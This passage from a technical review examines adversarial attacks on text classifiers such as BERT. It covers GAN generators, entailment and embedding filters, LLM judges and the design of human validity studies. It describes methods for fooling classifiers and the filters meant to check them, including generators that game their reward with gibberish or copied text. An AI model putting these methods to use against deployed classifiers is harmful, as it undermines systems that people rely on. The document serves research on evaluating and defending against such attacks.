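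$$L = \lambda_1\big(\lambda_2 L_{\text{s2s}} + (1-\lambda_2)L_{\text{sem}}\big) + (1-\lambda_1)\log p(y \mid x^*).$$

$L_{\text{s2s}}$ penalises failure to reproduce the original words. $L_{\text{sem}}$ is meant to reward similarity between the average word embeddings of the two texts, although the printed formula seems to lack a minus sign and would reward dissimilarity. The last term, the victim loss, depends on $p(y \mid x^*)$, the probability that the victim still assigns to the original label $y$. This loss has no lower bound. Cutting the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001, so training keeps rewarding the generator for making the victim more certain that $y$ is wrong.

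The basic version of the attack worked almost only on negative reviews. The victim classifier's overall accuracy after the attack was 66.0%, but it was still right on 99.8% of positive reviews and only 28.4% of negative ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that adding positive words to every input is easier to learn than making opposite changes for the two classes. They balanced the attack by using the larger of the two classes' victim losses in each batch.

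Two colleagues then read a small sample of rewrites from the balanced version and three later ones. Xu and colleagues had tuned the attacks to similar strength, leaving the victim classifier 74% to 77% accurate.

| Version | Victim accuracy, positive / negative reviews | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.8% / 28.4% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
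| Balanced | 72.3% / 78.8% | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Label smoothing | 77.8% / 70.4% | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Label smoothing and counter-fitted embeddings | 66.5% / 86.7% | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Label smoothing, counter-fitted embeddings and copying | 70.9% / 83.8% | 68% | 2% | 30% |

In the balanced version, 80% of the rewrites had no sentiment that the annotators could recognise. The attack destroyed the label ten times as often as it reversed it, so swaps like "great" to "awful" explain only some of the label changes. A two-class classifier must assign one of its labels to any string of words, and nothing in its training determines which label it assigns to gibberish. Without a discriminator, the generator can lower the victim loss by producing gibberish, and only the similarity terms limit this.

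### Three repairs

With label smoothing, the generator is trained to move the victim's prediction for a negative review toward a split such as 60% positive and 40% negative, instead of 100% positive. With a cross-entropy loss against that target, a rewrite that the victim classifies as positive with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.67, while one at 99% has a loss of 1.85. Because the loss is now lower just past the decision boundary than at near-certainty, training is less likely to push the generator to fill a review with praise. This fix works for any classification task.

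Counter-fitted embeddings correct a fault in the similarity term. Ordinary word embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "cheap" and "pricey" end up close and the similarity term barely penalizes swapping them. Counter-fitting uses dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Xu and colleagues chose it with sentiment in mind, and it should help less where the label doesn't depend on opposites.

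Copying limits how much the generator can rewrite. A classifier with an attention layer, which weights words by their importance to its prediction, ranks the words of the original. The generator replaces only the top few and copies the rest. But the top few are typically words like "awesome" and "bad", which human readers also use to judge the label, so copying needs the other two repairs to control the replacements. Copying mainly kept the output closer to the original wording, and agreement on sentiment rose only from 64% to 68%.

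The repairs mostly worked by making the sentiment recognisable again. The share of rewrites with unrecognisable sentiment fell from 80% to 30%, while the share with reversed sentiment was small throughout. Agreement rose from 12% to 46% with the smoothed version, but that version also dropped the balancing term, so either change could explain the rise. The sample was small and both annotators were team members, so differences of a few points mean little.

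In a larger test, crowd workers judged the paraphrase quality, naturalness and sentiment of 50 successful rewrites from each of three attacks, at each of two attack strengths. TextFooler's rewrites were more natural and closer to the original than the repaired generator's, but the repaired generator kept the original sentiment more often. An attack can therefore stay closer to the original text and still change the label more often. In one example, the generator changed "avoid when looking into a home" to "canceling when looking into a home". The new wording is odd, but the review still complains of "plenty of headaches" and is still negative.

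The generator was also fast. Once trained, it took 0.03 seconds per rewrite, against one second for TextFooler.

Xu and colleagues also used their generator for defence. They trained a copy of the victim classifier alongside it, using both original and rewritten reviews. For comparison, they trained other copies on examples from TextFooler and from HotFlip, an attack that uses the victim's gradients to choose word swaps. They then tested every version against all three attacks and a fourth, TYC, whose output is largely gibberish. The table shows each classifier's accuracy under attack.

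| Classifier | Attacked by TextFooler | Attacked by HotFlip | Attacked by TYC | Attacked by the generator, without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original victim | 73.6% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| Trained on HotFlip examples | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Trained on TextFooler examples | 74.5% | 80.1% | 73.1% | 86.3% |
| Trained alongside the generator | 76.5% | 97.1% | 76.0% | 90.0% |

The joint training made the classifier much stronger against HotFlip and the generator itself, but it gained only 2.9 points against TextFooler and 0.7 against TYC. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from 96.8% to 97.2%. Training on HotFlip's examples made the classifier weaker against three of the four attacks, including HotFlip. Xu and colleagues suspect that those low-quality examples added noise.

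All these figures are measured against the original label, and all the training examples keep that label. A classifier that correctly detected a real change of sentiment would therefore score lower in this table. Training on rewrites that keep the old label after their sentiment has changed also teaches the classifier to ignore the change.

### Genuine errors that don't flip

The opening example contained five rewrites that had become truly negative while the victim still labelled them positive. Those are genuine errors, but the attack records them as failures because the prediction stayed the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call them invariance adversarial examples. In the notation used earlier, the victim was right about the original $x$, and the altered input $x^*$ stays within a set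 distance of it and satisfies

$$f(x^*) = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x).$$

$x^*$ must also have a recognisable label, which rules out gibberish. The usual kind of attack, called sensitivity-based, relies on the distance limit to keep the true label.

Their experiments on handwritten digits show that guaranteeing a classifier's answer against small changes can guarantee a wrong answer when those changes alter the true label. For at least 87% of test images, their classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within that limit so that people would read a different digit. An automated method changed the label for people in 37 of 100 images, and a researcher editing by hand changed it in 88% of 50. On the automated set, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the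 time but agreed with people on only 63% of the images. On the hand-made set, it agreed with people on 12%.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance measure. A measure suits a task if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. They prove that building such a measure is as hard as classifying every input correctly, because anyone who had one could label a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The result covers any measure of similarity, so it also applies to text. A similarity term that never let the label change would have to contain a perfect sentiment classifier. Word embeddings and reconstruction losses are far from perfect classifiers, so they can reduce label changes but not rule them out.

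Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT on an inference task while randomly replacing words with near-synonyms, a standard way to make a classifier less sensitive to wording. The success rate of synonym attacks, which try to change the prediction, fell from 36% to 11%. They also ran an antonym attack, which replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. Its success rate rose from 56% to 63% with BERT and from 56% to 67% with RoBERTa, a related model.

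To remedy this, Chen and colleagues train on both kinds of change, pulling a sentence's internal representation towards its synonym versions and pushing it away from its antonym versions. For BERT, the better of two variants reduced the success rate of antonym attacks to 34%, but synonym attacks succeeded 26% of the time, more than twice the rate under synonym training alone. The method assumes that an antonym changes the true label, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge isn't always so. Human judges would have to confirm the change for each sentence.

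## What does an entailment check test, and why do GAN outputs fail it?

Asking people whether each rewritten sentence keeps its meaning is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a program instead. An entailment check gives a natural language inference model the original sentence and the rewrite, and rejects the rewrite if the model doesn't find the required relation between them. Most of the GAN outputs shown in papers would fail a strict check because they describe different people or events from the original. But a rewrite can fail the check and still keep its label, and the check also makes mistakes.

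### Three rules

The inference model takes a premise and a hypothesis, in that order, and returns probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction that add up to one. Write $E(a \to b)$ for the probability of entailment when $a$ is the premise and $b$ the hypothesis, and $C(a \to b)$ for the probability of contradiction. For an original $x$, a rewrite $x^*$ and a threshold $t$, the three common rules are:

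- No contradiction: $C(x \to x^*) < t$.
- One-way entailment: $E(x \to x^*) \geq t$.
- Mutual entailment: $E(x \to x^*) \geq t$ and $E(x^* \to x) \geq t$.

With a model that makes no mistakes, each rule is stricter than the one before it. For the original "The movie is great", they give these results:

| Rewrite | No contradiction | One-way entailment | Mutual entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is great. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
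| The movie is good. | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The movie is long. | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The movie is awful. | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, use the first rule to protect the label. They reject a rewrite if the probability of contradiction is 0.2 or more. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, use a softer version of the third rule. They average the two directions,

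$$\mathrm{MI}(x, x^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(x \to x^*) + E(x^* \to x)\big],$$

and discard rewrites that score below 0.5. The average lets one direction make up for the other. A rewrite with 0.98 in one direction and 0.04 in the other averages 0.51 and passes, so "The movie is good" could get through.

### Entailment as the task and as the filter

Entailment can also be the victim model's task. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, the premise is "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis is about a runner heading for that line. The victim answered entailment with 86% confidence before the attack and contradiction with 43% confidence after it. The premise comes from the dataset, and the attack is meant to make the victim misjudge the pair.

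An entailment filter uses a different model from the victim to test whether the original sentence, as the premise, entails the rewrite, as the hypothesis. When an attack rewrites the hypothesis in an inference dataset, the victim compares the dataset's premise with the rewritten hypothesis, while the filter compares the original hypothesis with the rewritten one.

### Six rewrites by the latent-space attack

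Zhao and colleagues print six adversarial hypotheses for two sentence pairs. The first pair has the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog", and the second is the pair about the man among the large trees. The table adds a plain reading of how each rewrite relates to the original hypothesis and which label is correct for the rewritten pair. This reading follows the usual convention in inference data that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene.

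| Original hypothesis | Rewrite | Does it follow from the original? | Does the original follow from it? | Correct task label | Victim's new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is walking his dog. | The man is walking by the dog. | Arguably | No | Contradiction | Entailment |
| The man is walking his dog. | The person is walking a dog. | Yes | No | Contradiction | Entailment |
| The man is walking his dog. | A man is winning a race. | No | No | Contradiction | Neutral |
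| The man is lost in the woods. | The man is lost at the woods. | Yes, despite the grammar | Yes | Neutral | Neutral |
| The man is lost in the woods. | The man is crying in the woods. | No | No | Neutral | Contradiction |
| The man is lost in the woods. | The man is lost in a bed. | No | No | Arguably contradiction | Contradiction |

"The person is walking a dog" passes the one-way rule, since a man is a person and his dog is a dog. It fails the mutual rule because the person might be a woman walking a neighbour's dog. "A man is winning a race" fails in both directions. But a man who is grilling is neither walking a dog nor winning a race, so the correct label is still contradiction in both cases, and both victim models were wrong.

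Five of the six rewrites keep their task label, but only one, "The man is lost at the woods", passes the mutual rule. According to the printed predictions, the victim model wrongly labeled the original sentence a contradiction and correctly labeled this rewrite neutral, so the attack fixed an error and the rewrite isn't an adversarial example. The four rewrites that did cause errors all fail the mutual rule. They keep the label but change the meaning, so they don't meet the full standard for a valid rewrite.

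Passing the one-way rule doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same either. Given the premise that a man walks among large trees, "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. That sentence entails "The man is in the woods", but so does the premise, so the correct label changes from neutral to entailment. Similarly, the negative review "The acting is great but the film is awful" entails "The acting is great", which is positive.

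If the filter judges entailment correctly, mutual entailment guarantees that the label stays the same on an inference task. Two sentences that entail each other are true in exactly the same situations, so any premise has the same relation to both. The guarantee is weaker for sentiment, because wording can convey an opinion that the facts don't. "The film is slow" and "The film is unhurried" could describe the same film, but the second sounds kinder.

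### Two outputs that have little to do with their sources

*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows two more pairs that it attributes to this attack, also from the Stanford inference corpus. "Two friends waiting for a family together" becomes "the two workers are married", and "a girl is playing at a looking man" becomes "a white preforming is lying on a beach". The paper comments that GAN-based methods tend to produce sentences unrelated to the original.

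The first rewrite passes the no-contradiction rule because two friends who are waiting could also be married workers. It fails the other two rules because neither sentence follows from the other. The no-contradiction rule allows any change of subject as long as the two sentences could both be true, so it does little to prevent this kind of change in meaning.

The source sentences are odd too. People wrote the corpus sentences, and few people would write "playing at a looking man". The attack's autoencoder produces phrases like this, so the printed sources may be its reconstructions. Wang and colleagues don't explain where the sources come from, and nothing else published appears to settle it. If they are reconstructions, the printed pairs don't show how the autoencoder changed the original sentences before the search began. The pairs also may not be typical, because Wang and colleagues chose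 them to introduce their own attack, which rewrites product reviews to suit a different product category.

### Why the outputs fail

The search measures only latent distance and the victim model's output, so no part of the attack compares the final sentence with the original. Even limiting the amount of change, as *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019) does, wouldn't guarantee entailment, because changing a single word can break it.

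Steps in the latent space often replace the people, places or actions in a sentence. Zhao and colleagues list five perturbations of "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach". None follows from the original, because each moves the scene from the beach to a grassy field, a path, a hill or a trail. Two of the new sentences also mention only one dog. The sentences used to probe Google Translate changed in similar ways. "Asian women" who were sitting became "Asian kids" who were standing, and elderly people walking down a city street became a man "walking down a street playing".

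Many of these perturbations can look similar to the original because they keep its overall sentence pattern, but they can still fail an entailment check. Replacing a detail with a different one of the same kind, such as a beach with a field, usually means that neither sentence entails the other. If the new detail is more general, such as "person" instead of "man", entailment holds in only one direction.

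The inverter may add to the problem. *AdvExpander* (2020), which proposes a rival attack, points out that Zhao and colleagues trained the inverter only on the original dataset and suggests that this may not be enough.

Some outputs fail because they have no clear meaning. Nobody can work out what "a white preforming" is, so a reader can be sure only that something is lying on a beach, and can't tell whether the sentence agrees with its source.

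### No measured pass rate

No published study appears to have reported how many outputs of a GAN-based attack pass an entailment check. The claim that most would fail the mutual rule is therefore an inference from published examples and human similarity ratings.

In the pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, people called 81% of the rewrites similar to the original for attacks on the weaker victim model and 58% for attacks on the stronger one. Morris and colleagues argue that similarity questions overstate how much meaning survives, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" is similar to a sentence about an electric guitar, but neither entails the other. The share of rewrites that would pass a correct mutual entailment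 check is therefore probably lower than either rating, though nobody has measured how much lower.

### Mistakes by the check

The one-way and mutual rules reject usable examples that add harmless details. "The movie is great and stars two newcomers" has the same sentiment as "The movie is great", but the original doesn't mention the newcomers, so the model should label the pair neutral and both rules would reject it.

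The no-contradiction rule allows harmful deletions. While training their generator, Roth and colleagues saw it cut the last six words from "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The shortened review no longer criticizes the film's entertainment value, but it doesn't contradict the original. They also require the two texts to be within 30 characters of each other in length, which rules out this 43-character cut.

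Entailment is also a relation between statements, so it suits questions poorly. Roth and colleagues tested attacks on a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they expect. One rival attack changed "How can I get some free technical information" to "When can I get some free technical information", and the classifier's label changed from description to number. The number class includes dates in this dataset, so the new label is probably correct, but neither question states anything that the other could contradict.

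Inference models can also be fooled, like other classifiers. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) trained a generator against one of the most popular entailment classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The training used only the classifier's entailment probabilities, without access to its weights. The generator wrote hypotheses without reading any premise, and the classifier labeled one of them as entailed by 97.40% of the test premises. A generator trained against an entailment filter could learn to write such sentences.

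An inference model, like a sentiment classifier, produces a score even when a sentence is meaningless, so its score for "a white preforming is lying on a beach" may be arbitrary. This conclusion comes from how the models work, not from a test on garbled GAN outputs. Roth and colleagues partly guard against the problem by requiring a separate language model to give each sentence at least a 0.5 probability of being acceptable English.

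Searching for sentences that pass a filter also tends to find ones the filter wrongly accepts. Roth and colleagues applied the same constraints to their trained generator and to a rival attack. In a small human test, only 59% of the generator's successful rewrites and 50% of the rival's kept the original label. Before the generator was trained to fool the victim model, all of its rewrites kept the label.

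### Embedding similarity

Many attacks instead filter by embedding similarity. They require the embeddings of the two sentences to point in nearly the same direction, for example with a cosine of at least 0.8. Roth and colleagues combine this threshold with their contradiction rule.

Similarity scores tend to be high for sentences on the same subject, even when the sentences contradict each other. Kassem and Saad give the example of "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop", which get a high BERTScore. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) attributes many of the changes in meaning that attacks produce to the similarity measure, and proposes a new encoder that is better at recognising antonyms.

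In Kassem and Saad's tests on BERT, two attacks produced rewrites with similar average cosine similarity but very different mutual entailment scores. A style-changing attack scored 75% on similarity and 58% on entailment, while their own attack scored 74% and 90%. People also found more valid examples in the outputs of their attack, which agrees with the entailment scores. But their attack used the entailment score as a training reward, which partly explains why it scored so high.

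### Language models as judges

A large language model can compare two sentences and explain the result. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built AVLLM to do this. They had GPT-4 score about 13,700 attacked texts from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning) and explain each score. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to produce similar scores and explanations.

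Their pilot study showed why a new check was needed. BAE, an attack that fills gaps with a masked language model's suggestions, had a flip rate of 99.6%, which fell to 11.7% after people removed the rewrites that changed the meaning. Its outputs still had an average BERTScore of 95.1%. A masked language model picks words that fit the gap, and both "like" and "hate" fit "I ... this movie". Attacks that use synonym lists can also change the meaning. TextFooler, for example, changed "the greatest movie ever" to "the worst movie ever".

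Zhou and colleagues then put different filters inside the attacks, so that when a filter rejected a rewrite, the search moved on to another candidate. The table gives their averages for four attacks on film reviews, with GPT-4 deciding which flips were valid. The third column is the second divided by the first.

| Filter | Flip rate | Flip rate counting only valid rewrites | Share of flips that are valid | Seconds per success |
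|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own constraints | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% | 2.9 |
| Sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 50% | 3.4 |
| Sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore of at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 40% | 8.1 |
| AVLLM score of at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 72% | 34.1 |
| AVLLM score of at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 81% | 64.9 |

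A very strict similarity threshold produces about the same share of valid flips as an AVLLM score of 3, but it rejects nearly all examples. AVLLM keeps about ten times as many valid examples but takes almost five times as long. The comparison is biased towards AVLLM, because AVLLM was trained on GPT-4's scores and GPT-4's judgments also determined which flips counted as valid.

Comparison with human scores is a more independent test. AVLLM matched the human score exactly 86% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 72% of the time. Each was within one point of the human score 99% of the time. But a one-point difference can change the outcome, since a 2 fails and a 3 passes when the threshold is 3. Exact agreement also depends on how varied the scores are. If people gave 80% of the texts a 1, a judge that always answered 1 would agree with them 80% of the time without detecting anything.

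A sentence can also get a high AVLLM score without being fluent. With AVLLM as the filter, BAE changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing". Zhou and colleagues trained and tested AVLLM only on attacks that swap words, and they list sentence-level attacks as future work, so its accuracy on GAN outputs, which can replace the whole sentence, is unknown.

A more recent test corrects for chance agreement. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether rewrites were equivalent to their originals, and two people checked 150 examples. It reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge agreed with each person (0.680 and 0.639) about as closely as the two people agreed with each other (0.634).

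If both people accepted 80% of the rewrites, a kappa of 0.634 would mean that they agreed on about 88% of them. Their kappa was higher, at 0.792, on whether a model's answer contained a hallucination. Equivalence of meaning was the harder question for both the people and the judge, so some of the judge's disagreements with human labels may come from ambiguous sentences rather than mistakes.

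## How many successful flips do people accept as valid?

In the largest human study of text attacks, by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the original label to 72% of the texts that had fooled a classifier. They also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of them. The study reports these results separately, so between 12% and 40% of the flips both kept their original label and raised no suspicion. None of the nine attacks tested uses a GAN. Other studies report different shares, partly because they test different attacks and partly because a few study design choices can make the same outputs look much better.

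### Designing a human study

The sample that people rate should contain only texts that flipped the victim model's prediction. Xu and colleagues point out in *Elephant in the Room* that failed attempts can raise quality scores by leaving the text unchanged. Suppose an attack flips 500 of 1,000 reviews, 60% of those flips are valid, and it returns the other 500 reviews unchanged. A sample drawn from all 1,000 outputs would be about 80% valid.

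Raters should label each output before they see the original. Someone who has just read "The movie is good" may take "The movie is tolerable" as mild praise, while someone who reads only the second sentence may take it as a complaint. Xu and colleagues show raters only the output when asking about sentiment and naturalness, and add the original only when asking whether one text paraphrases the other. Dyrmishi and colleagues also let no rater label both versions of a text.

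The label question needs a "cannot tell" option. Without it, raters have to guess the label of gibberish, and with two classes about half of their guesses will match the original label. Most rewrites from the balanced version of Xu and colleagues' own generator had no recognisable sentiment, so forced guesses would have raised agreement with the original label from 12% to about 52%.

Human raters need separate questions about naturalness and meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The review is still positive, but few people would write it that way. A rater asked only about overall quality could score it well for keeping its label, despite the strange wording.

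Readers can't judge how many labels an attack changed unless the study also reports how often people label the unaltered texts correctly. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues labeled 89% of the originals correctly, so if people give the original label to 89% of an attack's outputs on similar texts, the attack has done no measurable harm to the labels. On simpler texts that people label correctly 99% of the time, the same 89% would mean that one output in ten had lost its label.

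Raters also need checking. Xu and colleagues gave crowd workers a quiz of ten questions with known answers, admitted those who got at least 80% right, and hid one more such question on every later page. They also sampled equal numbers of positive and negative original reviews. A worker who always clicks "positive" would score 50% on that sample but 100% on one made only from positive reviews.

A study should report how far the raters agree. If 75% of all answers match the original labels, three in four people may have read every text correctly, in which case a majority vote among many raters would pass nearly all the texts. Or everyone may have read the same three quarters of the texts correctly and the rest wrongly, in which case the vote would pass only 75%. Small panels can also pass unreadable texts by chance. If five people guess at a text with two possible labels, the majority picks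 the original label half of the time. Requiring four of the five to pick it lowers that to 19%.

Few early papers met these standards. Dyrmishi and colleagues list the human tests of the best-known attacks and count two participants for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, and six for PWWS, another synonym attack. Three of the papers they list had no human test.

### Six attacks at equal strength

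*Elephant in the Room* compares six attacks on review classifiers. Three add noise to the word embeddings and then pick the nearest real words. The other three, HotFlip, TYC and TextFooler, replace words one at a time.

Xu and colleagues adjusted the attacks to lower the victim's accuracy to similar levels before comparing their outputs. This matters because most attacks can flip more predictions by damaging the text more. As the simplest embedding attack lowered a victim's accuracy on short Yelp reviews from 93% to 73%, its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the original reviews, fell from 34.6 to 2.7. TextFooler still scored 88.5 when it lowered the same victim's accuracy to 74%.

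Human judges rated only the three word-replacing attacks, with 50 rewrites for each attack at each of two strengths. Xu and colleagues conclude that all three sacrifice the original sentiment to succeed, and that they partly "cheat" by reversing it. But for HotFlip and TextFooler, agreement with the original sentiment was higher at the greater strength, whereas a steady trade-off would have lowered it. With 50 texts per setting, sampling error alone can reach 14 percentage points either way, so this comparison is weak evidence for or against a trade-off.

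The human judgments also revealed flaws in some of the automatic measures. HotFlip's rewrites had high word overlap with the originals, but the judges found them poor paraphrases. A BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English did even worse in an early trial, rating word salad as very acceptable. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a score based on a language model's probabilities, which agreed well with the human ratings of fluency.

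### Constraints set from human judgments

Morris and colleagues examined two synonym attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. On a five-point scale for preserved meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues required. On short film reviews, people told altered texts from real ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

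The rewrites introduced grammatical errors 38% of the time, as measured by LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, not by the human judges. The rate was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for the genetic attack.

They then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler's attacks on BERT classifiers. Cosine similarity had to be at least 0.9 between the original word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences. The changes also could not introduce new errors detected by LanguageTool.

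| Data | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Stanford inference corpus | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MultiNLI inference corpus | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

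The flip rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limit on word similarity. Removing that limit raised the rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. Most of the original flips had depended on replacements that weren't close synonyms.

The true share of valid flips is probably higher than the 6% to 16% that survived the strict similarity limit on the three sets of reviews. The filter comparison by Zhou and colleagues showed that such a limit also rejects many good rewrites.

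The experiment also shows why flip rates are a poor way to rank attacks. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than the genetic attack, but it also allowed looser replacements. When both attacks used TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1%. TextAttack, a software library for running such attacks, now warns users about this, and its documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends using human evaluation to set the limits.

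### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, taken from film reviews and Yelp. Each participant first read five rewrites mixed with five originals, chose a sentiment for each and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, participants saw rewrites beside their originals and rated, from 1 to 4, whether the rewrites kept the meaning.

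| Attack | How it searches for words | Original label | Suspected as altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
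| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Unaltered texts | None | 88.8% | 21.4% | Not applicable |

Text from the first four attacks kept its original label about as often as unaltered text. BAE and CLARE did little better than chance at preserving the label, although people suspected their rewrites less often than those of most other attacks. Both take their replacements from a masked language model, so they can produce fairly natural text that no longer fits the original label.

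The label question had no "cannot tell" option, so the 55.4% figure doesn't distinguish rewrites with unclear sentiment from those with reversed sentiment. If no rewrite reversed the sentiment and people guessed at the unclear ones, only about 11% of the rewrites had a recognisable original sentiment. If every rewrite was clear, 45% had reversed the sentiment.

Changing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear but had no measurable effect on the label. That makes sense for reviews, where one word can reverse an opinion. Limiting the number of edits should therefore improve naturalness more than validity.

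Participants were less likely to suspect a rewrite when they noticed grammatical errors (45%) than when they noticed none (73%), presumably because human reviewers make mistakes too. Unclear meaning aroused much more suspicion than grammatical errors did. Participants suspected 87% of the least clear rewrites and 26% of the clearest. A grammar checker can't replace their judgment of clarity, and its results also differed from theirs on errors. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the rewrites, while people comparing them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

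All these texts are reviews, and the study deliberately gave small and large edits equal weight, so the overall 72% isn't the rate an attacker would get in ordinary use.

### Filtering for a benchmark, and recent checks

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) is a benchmark of attacked texts for several language tasks. Five annotators label each candidate text, which is included only if at least four choose the original label. The filter rates average 85.8% for film-review sentiment and 87.1% for an entailment task, and range from about 60% to 92% depending on the attack.

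Human filtering is one phase of the curation, so these rates may include texts that automatic checks had already removed. The consensus rule is also strict, but strictness alone can't explain rejection rates near 86%. If each annotator independently had the 89% accuracy that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured on unaltered reviews, the rule would reject about 10% of ordinary texts. Even the accepted texts aren't all fluent, because some attacks insert typos on purpose and the rule requires agreement only on the label.

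Recent studies use better questions but still tend to rely on small panels or model judges. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which attacks detectors of toxic and sensitive text, had four people judge label, meaning and naturalness separately. *LBA* (2026) compares word-swapping attacks that receive only the victim model's predicted label, and uses GPT-4o to judge their outputs. On film reviews, the five attacks scored between 61% and 66% for keeping the meaning but only 28% to 38% for fluency. On news stories, three of them scored 10% to 14% for fluency.

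Pretrained language models can preserve the label more often. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), a language model rewrites true and false claims using 23 persuasion techniques, and annotators then judge the rewritten claims. The study dropped every technique that kept the verdict in 80% of cases or fewer. The remaining fifteen kept it in 90.2% of cases on average, and most of their failures produced ambiguous claims rather than reversed verdicts. The average would probably be somewhat lower on a new sample, because the techniques were selected and scored on the same sample, which favours those that happened to do well in it.

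### What whole-sentence generators do differently

Invalid output is therefore a general problem of text attacks, even without a victim loss or a GAN, though the kinds of failure differ. A word-swapping attack leaves most of the sentence in place, so it usually causes a wrong synonym, a reversed opinion or broken agreement between words. A generator that writes the whole sentence can also replace the subject, lose content in reconstruction, scramble the syntax throughout, or produce nearly the same sentence for many different inputs.

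A GAN's output can also be fluent but carry the wrong label. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested a GAN called CT-GAN on Adversarial NLI, an inference dataset in which people wrote hypotheses to fool a classifier. CT-GAN reads the premise and writes a new hypothesis, which inherits the label of the human one. Training rewarded hypotheses that resembled the human attacks and that the classifier gave a different label from the inherited one. The generator usually copied a phrase from the premise.

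One premise gives the date in 2005 when a comedy show was first broadcast. The human-written hypothesis says the show began a year later, which contradicts the premise. CT-GAN repeated the hypothesis with the correct date, so the premise now entails it, but the example is still labeled "contradiction". A classifier that correctly predicts "entailment" therefore counts as fooled. This kind of copying is an easy way to get a reward, because the text is fluent and the classifier's prediction reliably differs from the original label.

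No published study appears to have used human judges to compare GAN attacks with word-swapping attacks at equal flip rates. Xu and colleagues matched the strength of their attacks but did not include a GAN. Sinha and colleagues ran CT-GAN and TextFooler on the same data but reported a rate of correct labels only for TextFooler and their own methods. The common impression that GAN outputs are worse than word swaps therefore comes from separate studies that used different victim models, tasks and questions.

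### Overstated weakness

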